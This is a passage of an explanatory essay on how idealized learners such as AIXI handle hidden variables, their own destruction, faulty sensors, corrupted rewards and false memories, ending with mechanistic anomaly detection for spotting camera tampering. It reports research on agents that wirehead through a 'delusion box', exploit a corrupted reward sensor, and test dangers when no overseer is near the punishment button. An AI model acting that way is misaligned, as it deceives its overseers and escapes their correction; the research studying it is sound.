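The readings can't provide that reason. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a 1997 theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which shows that coarsening at random is compatible with every distribution of observations when the possibilities are finite. For the camera, a version of Unlinked fits any figures perfectly if the lamp's rate is the fraction of visible frames in which the lamp is lit and the shutter's rate is the fraction of frames that are blank. So a robot that only watches can never refute Unlinked.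 If its prior favours Unlinked, it will go on favouring it in every room where the frames are independent of one another, including all the rooms with glare shutters.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial that measures patients' blood pressure before and after treatment, but some patients drop out. The researchers can count the dropouts and measure how the drug affected the patients who stayed, but they cannot measure how it affected the dropouts. In one real study, the doctors judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different.

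According to *Robust Probability Updating*, the mistake in these puzzles is using a set of possibilities that leaves out the process behind the observation. Solomonoff's learner avoids this mistake, because its hypotheses include programs that simulate the lamp, the shutter and every computable link between them. But this isn't enough to give it the right answer, because the data never favour the right program over Unlinked.

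### Reporting a range

If watching can't settle how often the lamp is lit, perhaps the robot should stop short of an answer. Econometricians call a question an identification problem if it would remain open however large the sample became. Manski's approach to such problems, partial identification, is to report every answer that fits the data and some assumptions one can defend. With no assumptions at all about the blanks, the bounds are

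lowest rate = (fraction lit among visible frames) × (fraction visible)

highest rate = lowest rate + (fraction blank).

For the robot, the lowest rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the highest is 55%. More frames of the same kind would help estimate these endpoints more precisely but would not narrow the gap between them.

The range can be so wide that it is nearly useless. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies the formula to a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Assuming that responses were missing at random gives 54.4%, so the precision of that figure comes almost entirely from the assumption.

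Dominitz and Manski say that people find that assumption attractive because it is very simple, which gives it "a surface appeal" under Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they point to wages as a case where the simple assumption is hard to believe. In standard economic theory, people take a job only if it pays more than some personal minimum, so a person's potential wage appears in the data only if it is high enough, much as the lamp appears mainly when it is dark. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, adds that the razor's advocates have not shown that choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions.

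He denies that a decision-maker has to choose one hypothesis. One alternative is to minimize the maximum regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one could have done knowing the truth. If the robot must give a single estimate of the lamp's rate and its penalty is the square of its error, the best estimate by this rule is 30%, the middle of the range, which can't be wrong by more than 25 percentage points. Unlinked's estimate of 10% could be wrong by 45 points, and is in fact wrong by 40.

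Assumptions can narrow the range, but they can also be wrong. For example, the robot might assume that the lamp's rate in blank frames is within 20 points of its rate in visible frames. The blank-frame rate then lies between 0% and 30%, and the overall rate between 5% and 20%. This narrower overall range is much more useful, but it excludes the true rate. In general, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

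A Bayesian might prefer to put a prior on how strongly the shutter depends on the lamp. Dominitz and Manski object that people seldom have a credible basis for such a prior. They have a point, since the data will never correct the prior. But if the robot kept open every hypothesis that fits its data, including Vanish, it could draw no conclusions about anything behind the coat. Dominitz and Manski use the word "nihilist" for a decision-maker who wastes credible information by allowing for too many possibilities. Manski thinks a scientist can reasonably expect green objects to stay green, because she knows something about light and assumes that physical properties are stable.

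A learner with a simplicity prior can also use background knowledge of this sort. Suppose the robot has already watched fifty other shutters close in bright light. A program with one rule for all shutters is now shorter than a program with the same rule and an exception for this shutter. The link is now what Yudkowsky calls an implied invisible, and Unlinked is the hypothesis that needs the exception. The simplicity prior seems most likely to mislead the robot when nothing else in its experience bears on whatever is blocking its view.

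### A second sensor, and an arm

Dominitz and Manski stress that an identification problem can be solved with data of a different type, but not with more of the same type. The robot could get such data from a thermometer beside the lamp. Suppose the thermometer reads "warm" in 90% of frames when the lamp is lit and 10% when it is dark, rates the robot can learn while the shutter is open. During blanks it should then read "warm" 18% of the time under Unlinked and 82% under Linked. Each "warm" reading favors Linked by about 2.2 bits, and each other reading favors Unlinked by the same amount. Linked can overcome its 5-bit handicap in five blank frames if at least four of them read "warm", which happens about 78% of the time when Linked is true. This assumes that closing the shutter doesn't affect the thermometer.

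A second camera can help even if it is no better than the first. Suppose it goes blank with probability 0.9 when the lamp is dark and 0.1 when the lamp is lit. It records a lit lamp in 45% of frames, a dark one in 5%, and nothing in the rest, so by itself it puts the lamp's rate between 45% and 95%. The first camera's range was 5% to 55%. Both cameras face the same lamp, so the robot can conclude that the rate is between 45% and 55% without a theory of why either camera goes blank.

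Manski gives a medical example of the same method. If the patients of three doctors have the same chance of survival, and the three doctors' records narrow it to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, that chance is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, contributes nothing because it contains the whole overlap of the other two. The assumption that the patients are alike needs more justification than the assumption that two cameras face one lamp.

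The robot also has an arm, and in some blank frames it can push the shutter open and look. Under Unlinked it will find the lamp lit 10% of the time, and under Linked 90%, so each lit lamp multiplies the odds for Linked by 9. Two in a row multiply them by 81, which is enough to overturn the 32 to 1 odds against Linked.

The robot should choose those frames by tossing a coin. If it looked only when its solar battery was full, it would look mostly after the lamp had been on for a while, so which frames it saw would again depend on the lamp. Grünwald and Halpern show that coarsening at random holds whenever a random process picks which sensor to consult, independently of the state of the world. Manski thinks an ideal randomized experiment may be the only setting where scientists agree that the missing-at-random assumption is highly credible. Real experiments fall short of this ideal when patients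 refuse their treatment or drop out. The robot's experiment would too if the shutter jammed when hot. If a fifth of its attempts to look failed, it would again know the lamp's rate behind the shutter only to within 20 percentage points.

The robot can test the link without seeing the lamp by flipping the lamp's switch at random and watching the shutter. The shutter will close in 90% of the frames with the switch on and 10% of those with it off, whereas the Unlinked hypothesis predicts 50% for both.

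So a robot can distinguish Linked from Unlinked by acting, but not by watching alone. Acting helps less against Vanish, under which the lamp returns whenever anything uncovers the camera. More sensors can provide evidence against Vanish. If the thermometer stays warm behind the coat and a meter shows the lamp still drawing current, Vanish needs an extra rule to explain each reading. At 12 bits per rule, the odds against it rise from 4,096 to 1 to about 69 billion to 1. But a single rule that the lamp vanishes while all its effects continue might be much shorter, and no action could test it.

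Having an arm doesn't guarantee that the robot will use it. A robot that cares only about predicting its readings has no reason to open the shutter, since its predictions are already as good as they can be. A robot that cares about the lamp gives Linked a probability of about 3%, so it will look only if it expects to lose less by looking than about 3% of what it would gain by discovering the link. If the link took 12 bits to describe instead of 5, that limit would fall to about 0.02%. AIXI had the same problem in the hell environment, where confidence based only on the prior kept the agent from collecting the data that would have corrected it. A fixed policy of opening the shutter in one blank frame out of every thousand, chosen at random, would avoid this problem and reveal the link fairly soon. But the shutter protects the camera from glare, so every look risks damaging the camera.

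## Can the agent foresee the end of its own observations?

A robot that keeps opening the shutter may burn out its camera. Its readings would then be blank forever, but its processor and arm would still work. Suppose there is also an anvil on a shelf above the robot, within the arm's reach. If the robot pulls the anvil down onto its processor, its readings and its reasoning both stop.

Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the example to 2008, when Yudkowsky remarked that AIXI and a computable version of it would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step, whatever happens to its hardware. The anvil problem is that such an agent seems to have no reason to expect that crushing its hardware will end its observations, and therefore no reason to avoid dropping the anvil.

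### Why an ending costs extra bits

In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI can't entertain its own death at all, because its hypotheses are programs that print readings, and there is still a next reading to predict after an anvil crushes it. This is too strong, because Solomonoff's pool includes programs that print for a while and then run forever without printing anything more. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, pointed out in a comment on the dialogue that these are hypotheses on which the history ends.

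Bensinger's better argument is about probability, and it applies even if we add programs that explicitly halt. Suppose a program called Carry On reproduces everything the robot has recorded and keeps printing frames of the room after the anvil lands. A second program, Halt, is the same except for an extra clause that stops it when an anvil fills the view. Say the clause takes 15 bits (the numbers are again illustrative). No anvil has landed yet, so both programs have predicted every reading equally well. The data therefore haven't offset Halt's extra 15 bits, and the robot favours Carry On by 32,768 to 1. A null signal, such as a blank in every later frame, is no more probable, because the clause that switches to blanks also takes bits and hasn't improved any prediction so far.

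At those odds, the robot thinks there is a 0.003% chance that the anvil will end its data. Suppose it also sees a 1% chance that dropping the anvil will reveal a way to raise its future reward by 10%. The expected gain is 0.1% of its future reward and the expected loss is about 0.003%, so it drops the anvil. AIXI doesn't value experiments for their own sake, but it runs one whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the risk. Bensinger suggests that it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls, perhaps more clearly without a dirty lens in the way.

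Xia objects that a Solomonoff learner can predict an endless null signal before seeing one. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it would take seriously a program that continues with 2 and then 0 forever. Bensinger grants this in *The Problem with AIXI*, but answers that when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, its whole history will be long and complicated, unlike a countdown, and every run of 0s in it will have ended with a 1. He thinks predicting the end of the data is more like predicting the word "pineapple" than like predicting 0 after 6, 4, 2.

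### A permanently black screen

Bensinger collected comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers. One saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving the observation "black" forever, with a fixed reward. A program can produce that sequence, so it is a computable environment, and AIXI gives it some weight. The same goes for damage to a robot's body. If the command that used to move the left arm moves the right arm after step 718, AIXI is in a different computable environment from the one where nothing changes. The researcher added that any learner, including a human, may fail to foresee a harm before experiencing it.

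The black screen shows that AIXI can represent something very much like death, but not that AIXI would think it likely, because the 15-bit handicap applies to the black screen too.

The point about unprecedented harms is harder to answer. A commenter on the dialogue said that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger agreed, but in reply to another commenter he distinguished a newborn, which might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, from AIXI, which might do so because its prior leads it to misread the data it has. He also conceded to the first commenter that his own criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually acquired one, so the dispute is about what AIXI could learn from data.

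The anonymous researcher suggested that designers could teach AIXI as parents teach children, by giving it very bad rewards whenever it tries something dangerous. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to avoid only the dangers its designers notice, and that small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Bensinger also argues that AIXI would observe that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it would have reason to test the cliff when nobody is there.

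### Evidence from other machines

Halt's extra clause counts against it only if nothing else in the robot's history requires a similar rule. One commenter proposed a set-up in which the robot is connected by cable to twenty similar robots and can read their observations and rewards. Suppose falling objects have crushed several of them, and each time that robot's feed went blank and its rewards fell to 0. Any program that reproduces these data needs a rule about crushed machines. Applying the rule to the robot's own feed doesn't make the program longer, but Carry On needs an exception for that feed. If the exception takes 10 bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that an anvil will make the robot's own feed go blank.

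The exception may take fewer bits than that. Another commenter pointed out that every program AIXI considers must already single out the part of the world whose readings it prints. Adding "except there" to the rule might then take only 3 bits, which would make the odds 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of losing all future reward. That should still be enough to keep the robot away from the anvil.

The same commenter imagined an agent running on several machines that share data. Whenever something destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act there. If it starts with five machines and loses them one by one until one is left, the simplest rule predicts that the next loss will leave it with none, so Xia's countdown can occur in a realistic history.

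The robot learns less from its own accidents. If a blow disables the camera for a while, the robot records blanks, which so far have always ended. If a power cut stops the processor, the robot records nothing, and its history runs straight from the last reading before the cut to the first one after it, so power cuts appear harmless in its records.

The robot could still learn of the danger from earlier blackouts if they followed a pattern. Suppose weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, dropped on the camera, caused blackouts of 10, 100 and 1,000 frames. The simplest rule predicts that a 50-kilogram anvil would cause a blackout of 10^50 frames. For an agent that values later rewards less, a blackout that long is practically the same as a permanent one.

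Bensinger's argument therefore works best against a robot that has never seen a similar machine break. He also argues that AIXI could not draw conclusions about itself from other machines, because it isn't among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. But the robot can apply the rule about crushed machines to its own feed without modelling its own reasoning. Another objection from the comments is that destroying one machine doesn't stop any other machine's data, so the survivors learn that a feed can go blank, but not that it can end.

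### Missing probability as a chance of death

For an agent that maximizes reward, it may not matter whether its feed goes blank or ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show this using semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at the next step, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If ν is the hypothesis, h the history and a the next action, the chance of death is

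L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over everything e that the agent could perceive next.

An observation that never arrives adds nothing to the expected reward. Every policy therefore has the same value as it would if, instead of dying, the agent permanently entered the black-screen state described earlier and always received zero reward there.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the history before giving any reward. Rewards are weighted 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the reward of death is fixed at zero, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe policy.

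In a world without death, subtracting 3 from every reward would lower the value of every policy by 3 and change no decisions. Here, it lowers the value of the safe policy by 3, to −2, but lowers the value of the risky policy by only 1, to −1/3, because the agent will probably die before most of the penalties apply. The agent now prefers the risky policy.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided another action offers some reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to threaten people. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

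An agent that has to learn about its environment assigns a lower probability to its own death the longer it survives. For example, a robot might compare a hypothesis that gives a 10% chance of death in every frame with a safe one that makes the same predictions, rescaled to sum to one. Each frame the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so they fall to about a tenth of their original value after 22 frames and a hundredth after 44. Only the robot's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and the robot can't update after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero even if the environment is dangerous.

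The robot isn't reasoning badly, because anyone who watched a single robot survive 44 frames would change their odds by the same factor. If the risk really is 10% per frame, only about one robot in a hundred survives long enough to become this overconfident, but an outside observer can also watch the other ninety-nine.

The robot's survival gives it no evidence about actions it avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff to certain death. If it suspects the jump is fatal and never jumps, it keeps that suspicion. Similarly, a robot that starts with a 0.003% estimate for the anvil will keep roughly that estimate until it learns something relevant or drops the anvil.

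Nothing in the mathematics connects the missing probability to anvils. A program may stop producing output because its computation gets stuck, and there is no particular reason for this to happen when an anvil lands. Hutter, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later wrote with Wyeth in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next and judging each policy by the worst possible continuation.

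If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 reward forever, and the two interpretations agree. But in the example with two actions, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent assumes it will get at least 1 per step even after the hypothesis stops making predictions. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and the safe policy 1, and subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the ranking. The agent's decisions no longer depend on the reward scale, but it also no longer treats the end of a hypothesis's predictions as the end of its own observations.

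### Learning from harmless tampering

Wyeth has also proposed a way for AIXI to learn about anvils from milder interference. Suppose an engineer holds a magnet near the processor, and the arm goes down although AIXI's calculation would have sent it up. On the natural extension of AIXI's definition to such cases, AIXI takes its past actions as given, so it can't learn from the magnet that physical events interfere with its choices. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game before taking over the controller, and who learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's bad moves.

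Wyeth's version of AIXI ignores its record of past actions and instead uses its observations to recalculate, at each step, what it would have chosen at every earlier step. If the camera shows the arm going down when the robot would have raised it, the robot has to explain the mismatch. One short explanation is that magnets near the processor affect the arm. Wyeth proves that when a computable process alters this agent's actions, any series of observations has the same probability as it would have for an undisturbed AIXI in a world whose rules include the alteration.

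He argues that engineers could tamper harmlessly with the processor while also teaching the robot about the physical world. The robot should then infer that an anvil could permanently interfere with the processor, possibly with zero reward forever, and avoid the anvil. It could do this without believing that its choices depend on its hardware.

To reach this conclusion from the theorem, Wyeth also assumes that engineers have built a very good approximation to AIXI, that it recalculates its choices correctly, and that the engineers supervise its early learning. He acknowledges that an approximation given more computing power might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for tampering.

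One commenter objected that human caution doesn't show that a learner can manage without a built-in warning, since humans avoid injury largely because it hurts, and people who can't feel pain maim themselves. Wyeth replied that designers could lower the reward whenever the robot risks harming its body, for example by giving it pain sensors. A commenter who accepted this answer added that the robot would receive pain signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model improved. Another commenter thought AIXI could predict the effects of damage to its hardware but not of a major upgrade. Wyeth agreed that upgrades may be harder to understand and called the question open.

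Bensinger's dialogue challenges the inference from magnets to anvils more directly. Some people who believe in an afterlife accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind, yet expect total destruction to free it. The robot has likewise experienced only mild tampering, and its arm has always recovered. It will expect worse from an anvil if one rule for all disturbances is shorter than a rule with an exception for the largest. That seems likely if the robot has also seen other machines break. But Wyeth's agent needs an accurate record of its past observations to recalculate its choices, and a blow to the robot's memory could also change the robot's record.

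## Can the agent tell a faulty sensor from a changed world?

When a reading doesn't fit the robot's theory, either the theory or the camera may be at fault. Suppose the lamp alternates, except that a complicated timer reverses it in about one frame in a hundred. A program called Timer simulates all of this and predicts every frame. A cruder program, Glitch, assumes that the lamp alternates perfectly and that the camera errs 1% of the time. Glitch is 200 bits shorter. (The numbers for the robot are illustrative here too.)

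Timer gives every frame probability 1. Glitch gives an ordinary frame 0.99 and an anomaly 0.01, so it loses 0.0145 bits to Timer on each ordinary frame and 6.64 bits on each anomaly. Glitch's average loss is about 0.0808 bits per frame. Because Timer is about 200 bits longer, Glitch stays ahead for about 2,475 frames. After 5,000 frames, Timer leads by about 204 bits. At one frame a minute, the robot takes about 41 hours to switch to Timer. If Timer were a million bits longer than Glitch, the switch would take more than 23 years.

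The robot predicts fairly well in the meantime, but it dismisses the only frames that reveal the timer as camera errors. It is much less likely to make the opposite mistake of seeing a law in random camera errors. If the camera errs at random, a program with an elaborate law for the errors has to predict random events, and the chance that a particular program starting 200 bits behind ever catches up is at most 2^(−200). A program that lists the errors doesn't gain either, because on average the list takes at least as many bits as it saves.

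Errors could also come from something that no program can simulate. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about sequences in which an adversary chooses every other bit and each bit in between copies the one before it. If the adversary controlled one camera and a second camera repeated whatever the first recorded, a person would soon learn to predict the second camera. But for some choices by the adversary, Solomonoff's mixture never becomes permanently confident that the copy will match. It assigns the remaining probability to the possibility of no further output. Rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol to sum to one solves the problem if the lawful part of the data is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works when the lawful part involves chance, but the question is open.

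### Is the fault in the camera or the lamp?

Timer explains the pattern in the readings, but the timer could be in the camera's circuit instead of the lamp's. If nothing except the camera responds to the lamp, the two versions predict the same observations, as Continue and Vanish do, and only the prior can favor one over the other.

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, work out when data can distinguish such accounts. A measurement anomaly changes only a quantity's recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the quantity itself and whatever it affects. Suppose the camera unexpectedly records a dark lamp, and the robot checks the thermometer from the shutter example, which is right 90% of the time. If camera faults and lamp faults are equally common, a "warm" reading makes a camera fault nine times as likely as a lamp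 fault.

Their method assumes that faults are rare and independent, so it prefers one fault to two unless the evidence is strong. This is also a preference for simple explanations, but simplicity is measured in faults instead of bits. They prove that, for a broad class of systems with a known causal structure, the data almost always determine how often each kind of fault occurs in a quantity that has recorded effects. If a quantity has no measured effects, the two kinds of fault look identical "even with infinite data". Even when the data determine the rates, the best possible classifier will sometimes get an individual case wrong.

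Suhr and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record showed a trip of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, more than three times the speed of sound, although the fare was $2.50 and the trip started and ended in almost the same place. The method classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified two $52 fares for very short trips as mechanistic anomalies, and $52 was the flat fare for Kennedy airport.

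The method also assumes that a recorded value does not affect the system it describes. An embedded agent breaks this assumption whenever it acts on its readings. For example, a robot designed to keep the lamp lit might press the switch each time the camera shows darkness. If the camera shows darkness by mistake, the robot turns off a lit lamp, and the thermometer reading falls as if the lamp had failed. To interpret that reading correctly, the robot needs a model that includes its own arm pressing the switch.

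### Agents that deceive themselves

The robot's arm could also hold a photograph of a lit lamp in front of the lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) call any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs a delusion box. The world's output passes through the box before reaching the agent, and each action includes a program for the box to run on that output. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents modelled on AIXI would use the box.

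- **The reward-seeker** programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It starts no later than when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.
- **The goal-seeker** wants its observations to satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It programs the box to display success. If this is five steps quicker than achieving the goal, it uses the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/32.
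- **The prediction-seeker** programs the box to produce something trivial to predict, such as 0 forever. All the worlds that contain a box have more prior weight together than the one true world has by itself. The agent therefore makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than it would make learning how everything else works.
- **The knowledge-seeker** wants to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. Output that it programmed itself can't tell it anything about the world behind the box, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

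Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But static from a broken camera should attract it too, because each random bit eliminates about half the weight of the remaining hypotheses.

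The agents that use the box correctly believe that it produces their readings, but their goals concern only the readings. Their use of the box is therefore not an error of induction, and a better prior wouldn't stop it. Using the box cuts the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker off from observing the rest of the world, while the reward-seeker can still observe it because it needs to change only the reward signal. If the world can overwrite the prediction-seeker's code, that agent needs information about threats, but collecting it means making prediction errors.

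### Cross-checking a corrupt reward

An agent that cares about the world will treat its readings as evidence, but may still be unable to tell which are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

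They show that this problem has no general solution if any kind of corruption is possible. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. For every world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes to keep every observed reward the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. Without further information, the robot can't tell which of its rewards is false, the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

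A simplicity prior would usually favour the ordinary world, because the mirror world needs extra code to reverse the signals. The robot would therefore trust its sensors by default, which is reasonable if most sensors work but doesn't help when one is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that tries to infer which of two places a person prefers. In the second place, the agent always sees her make the choice that favours staying, yet she leaves half the time. She may prefer the second place but manage to stay only half the time. Or she may prefer the first place and try to leave, succeeding half the time, while the agent misperceives her choice. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers corruption unlikely will choose the first explanation, and if that is wrong, it will stay in the wrong place forever.

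Knowing that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. In another of their theorems, an agent knows that at most two of n risky states are corrupt, and it can go to any state and stay there. It uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. For almost any prior, some world in the class leads it to settle in a state with true reward 1/n (0.1 per step if there are ten risky states), although another state has true reward 1.

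In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt, the observed reward can be too high, and no other reading will contradict it. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about one state from another. For example, a robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the agent receives the same report in both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the report must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. If the agent received a report about each state only while in that state, the same values would rule out only the possibility that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

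More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from one known not to be corrupt, or from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, five observing states are enough, since at least three will show the true reward. If the agent can observe every state in one of these ways and can always get from any state to any other, it learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret then tends to zero.

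An agent with too few viewpoints can still limit its losses by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilization. If no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Always choosing the state with the highest observed reward could lead to an average regret of nearly 1 per step.

The cross-checking theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and that most places are free of it. This fits a sensor that fails only in the shower. But a scratch on the robot's lens moves with the robot, so five views through that lens aren't five independent reports. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent without further assumptions can't tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

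### A memory of things that never happened

The robot also has to remember what it saw from each viewpoint, and the world can change that memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such changes.

The agent can detect some faults. A deterministic agent can recalculate its past choices, as Wyeth's version of AIXI does. If its memory contains an action it would not have chosen, and nothing has altered its decision procedure or its actions, the memory must be false. But if a magnet moved a robot's arm, an accurate memory of the movement would also differ from the action the robot recalculates.

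Other false memories pass this test. Suppose the robot records 100 frames, then the world erases the last 50 and changes the last remaining reading, and this process repeats. The remaining record contains only actions the robot would have taken, so the recalculation reveals no error. The number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to elapsed time.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing frames. But Orseau and Ring argue that the world can still deceive reward-seekers and prediction-seekers without limit, because in some worlds these agents eventually become predictable. The world can then calculate what they would have done and write a complete false history. It could switch at every step between a history in which the lamp was always lit and one in which it was always dark. Each history would match the robot's clock and decision procedure.

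Orseau and Ring think the world could deceive a knowledge-seeker in this way only finitely many times, because the knowledge-seeker's actions never become consistently predictable. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, since some simple transformation of the true history might also pass the test.

Randomness helps an agent that can't rely on its memory. In one of their examples, the world keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only for an action different from the one the agent took at the second step. A deterministic agent takes the same action every time it is in the same memory state, so it never receives a reward. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions receives the reward half the time.

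Suppose instead that the agent knows its memory may be false. Its current memory is its only evidence, and it doesn't know how long it has existed. Orseau and Ring propose a version of Occam's razor for this situation. It weights each world by how simple it is and how often it would produce the current memory, with earlier times counting more.

This rule can favour a world in which the agent's memory is fabricated. Suppose the memory is a random-looking string of L bits. In one world, the memory records the agent's actions. The program for that world is short, but only one of the 2^L possible action sequences would have produced the string, so specifying that sequence takes L bits. In another world, the string has been in memory from the beginning, and the program has to contain all L bits. Both explanations therefore need about L bits. But the world that records actions takes L steps to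 produce the string, and the rule gives less weight to later times, so the world with the fabricated memory gets more weight.

This result depends on treating all past sequences of actions as equally likely. Orseau and Ring do this to avoid a regress. Otherwise, the agent would need to know its past to choose an action, but it could reconstruct that past only if it already knew how it chooses actions. They suggest that there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to past action sequences.

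### Looking inside the predictor

If the readings and the memory can't reveal tampering, the computation that predicts the readings might. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, explores this possibility in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a machine learning system predicts extremely well what the cameras will show. The goal is to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras to make it look that way.

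A system can predict camera images without reporting this difference, because both cases produce the same images. Asking it about the diamond directly may not help. Suppose engineers train it to answer "is the diamond there?" and use the camera footage to decide which answers are correct. It could learn to report whether the diamond is there or whether the cameras show it there. If someone fakes the footage in one frame per thousand, the camera rule still matches every label. The diamond rule has to encode the mislabelled frames as errors, which adds about 0.011 bits per frame to its total description length. Even if the camera rule itself is 50 bits longer, its total becomes shorter after about 4,400 frames. More data eventually corrected the robot's mistake about the timer, but here it favours the rule that repeats the engineers' mistakes. If no tampering occurs during training, both rules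 fit perfectly and the choice depends on the prior.

Christiano hopes to distinguish predictions of ordinary camera images from predictions of tampered ones by how they arise. Normally the predicted images are consistent with one another because they show one real scene. If someone tampers with the cameras, the images are consistent because the tamperer designed them to be. These seem to be distinct mechanisms, so a detector that examined the predictor's internal computation might flag predictions that the normal one did not produce. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether a detector can always tell such mechanisms apart with a realistic amount of computation.

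Christiano's hardest example comes from arithmetic. Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether a^n leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost all other numbers fail. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself. If someone uses the test to search for a prime with a property that primes rarely have, the search may return a Carmichael number instead. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a reassuring camera image, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

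Better tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a counterexample to Christiano's hope. But mathematicians used Fermat's test long before they found the better ones, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive those automatically from Fermat's test. Training could similarly produce a good predictor without also producing a way to detect tampering. Christiano knows of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can distinguish. He still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Solomonoff's learner wouldn't have this difficulty, since with unlimited computation it could factor the number.

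The experimental evidence so far is mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on language models trained to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts. The detectors used the models' internal features and identified anomalies very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a different test, which counts a new output as sharing a mechanism with outputs from a trusted set to the extent that they depend on the same network parameters.

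Researchers have not settled how to define a mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that detecting anomalous mechanisms requires confidence about what counts as a single mechanism, and that one leading family of methods identifies which features of a network are active but not which mechanisms are. A former ARC researcher writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is also unclear when an explanation of a model's behaviour is good enough.

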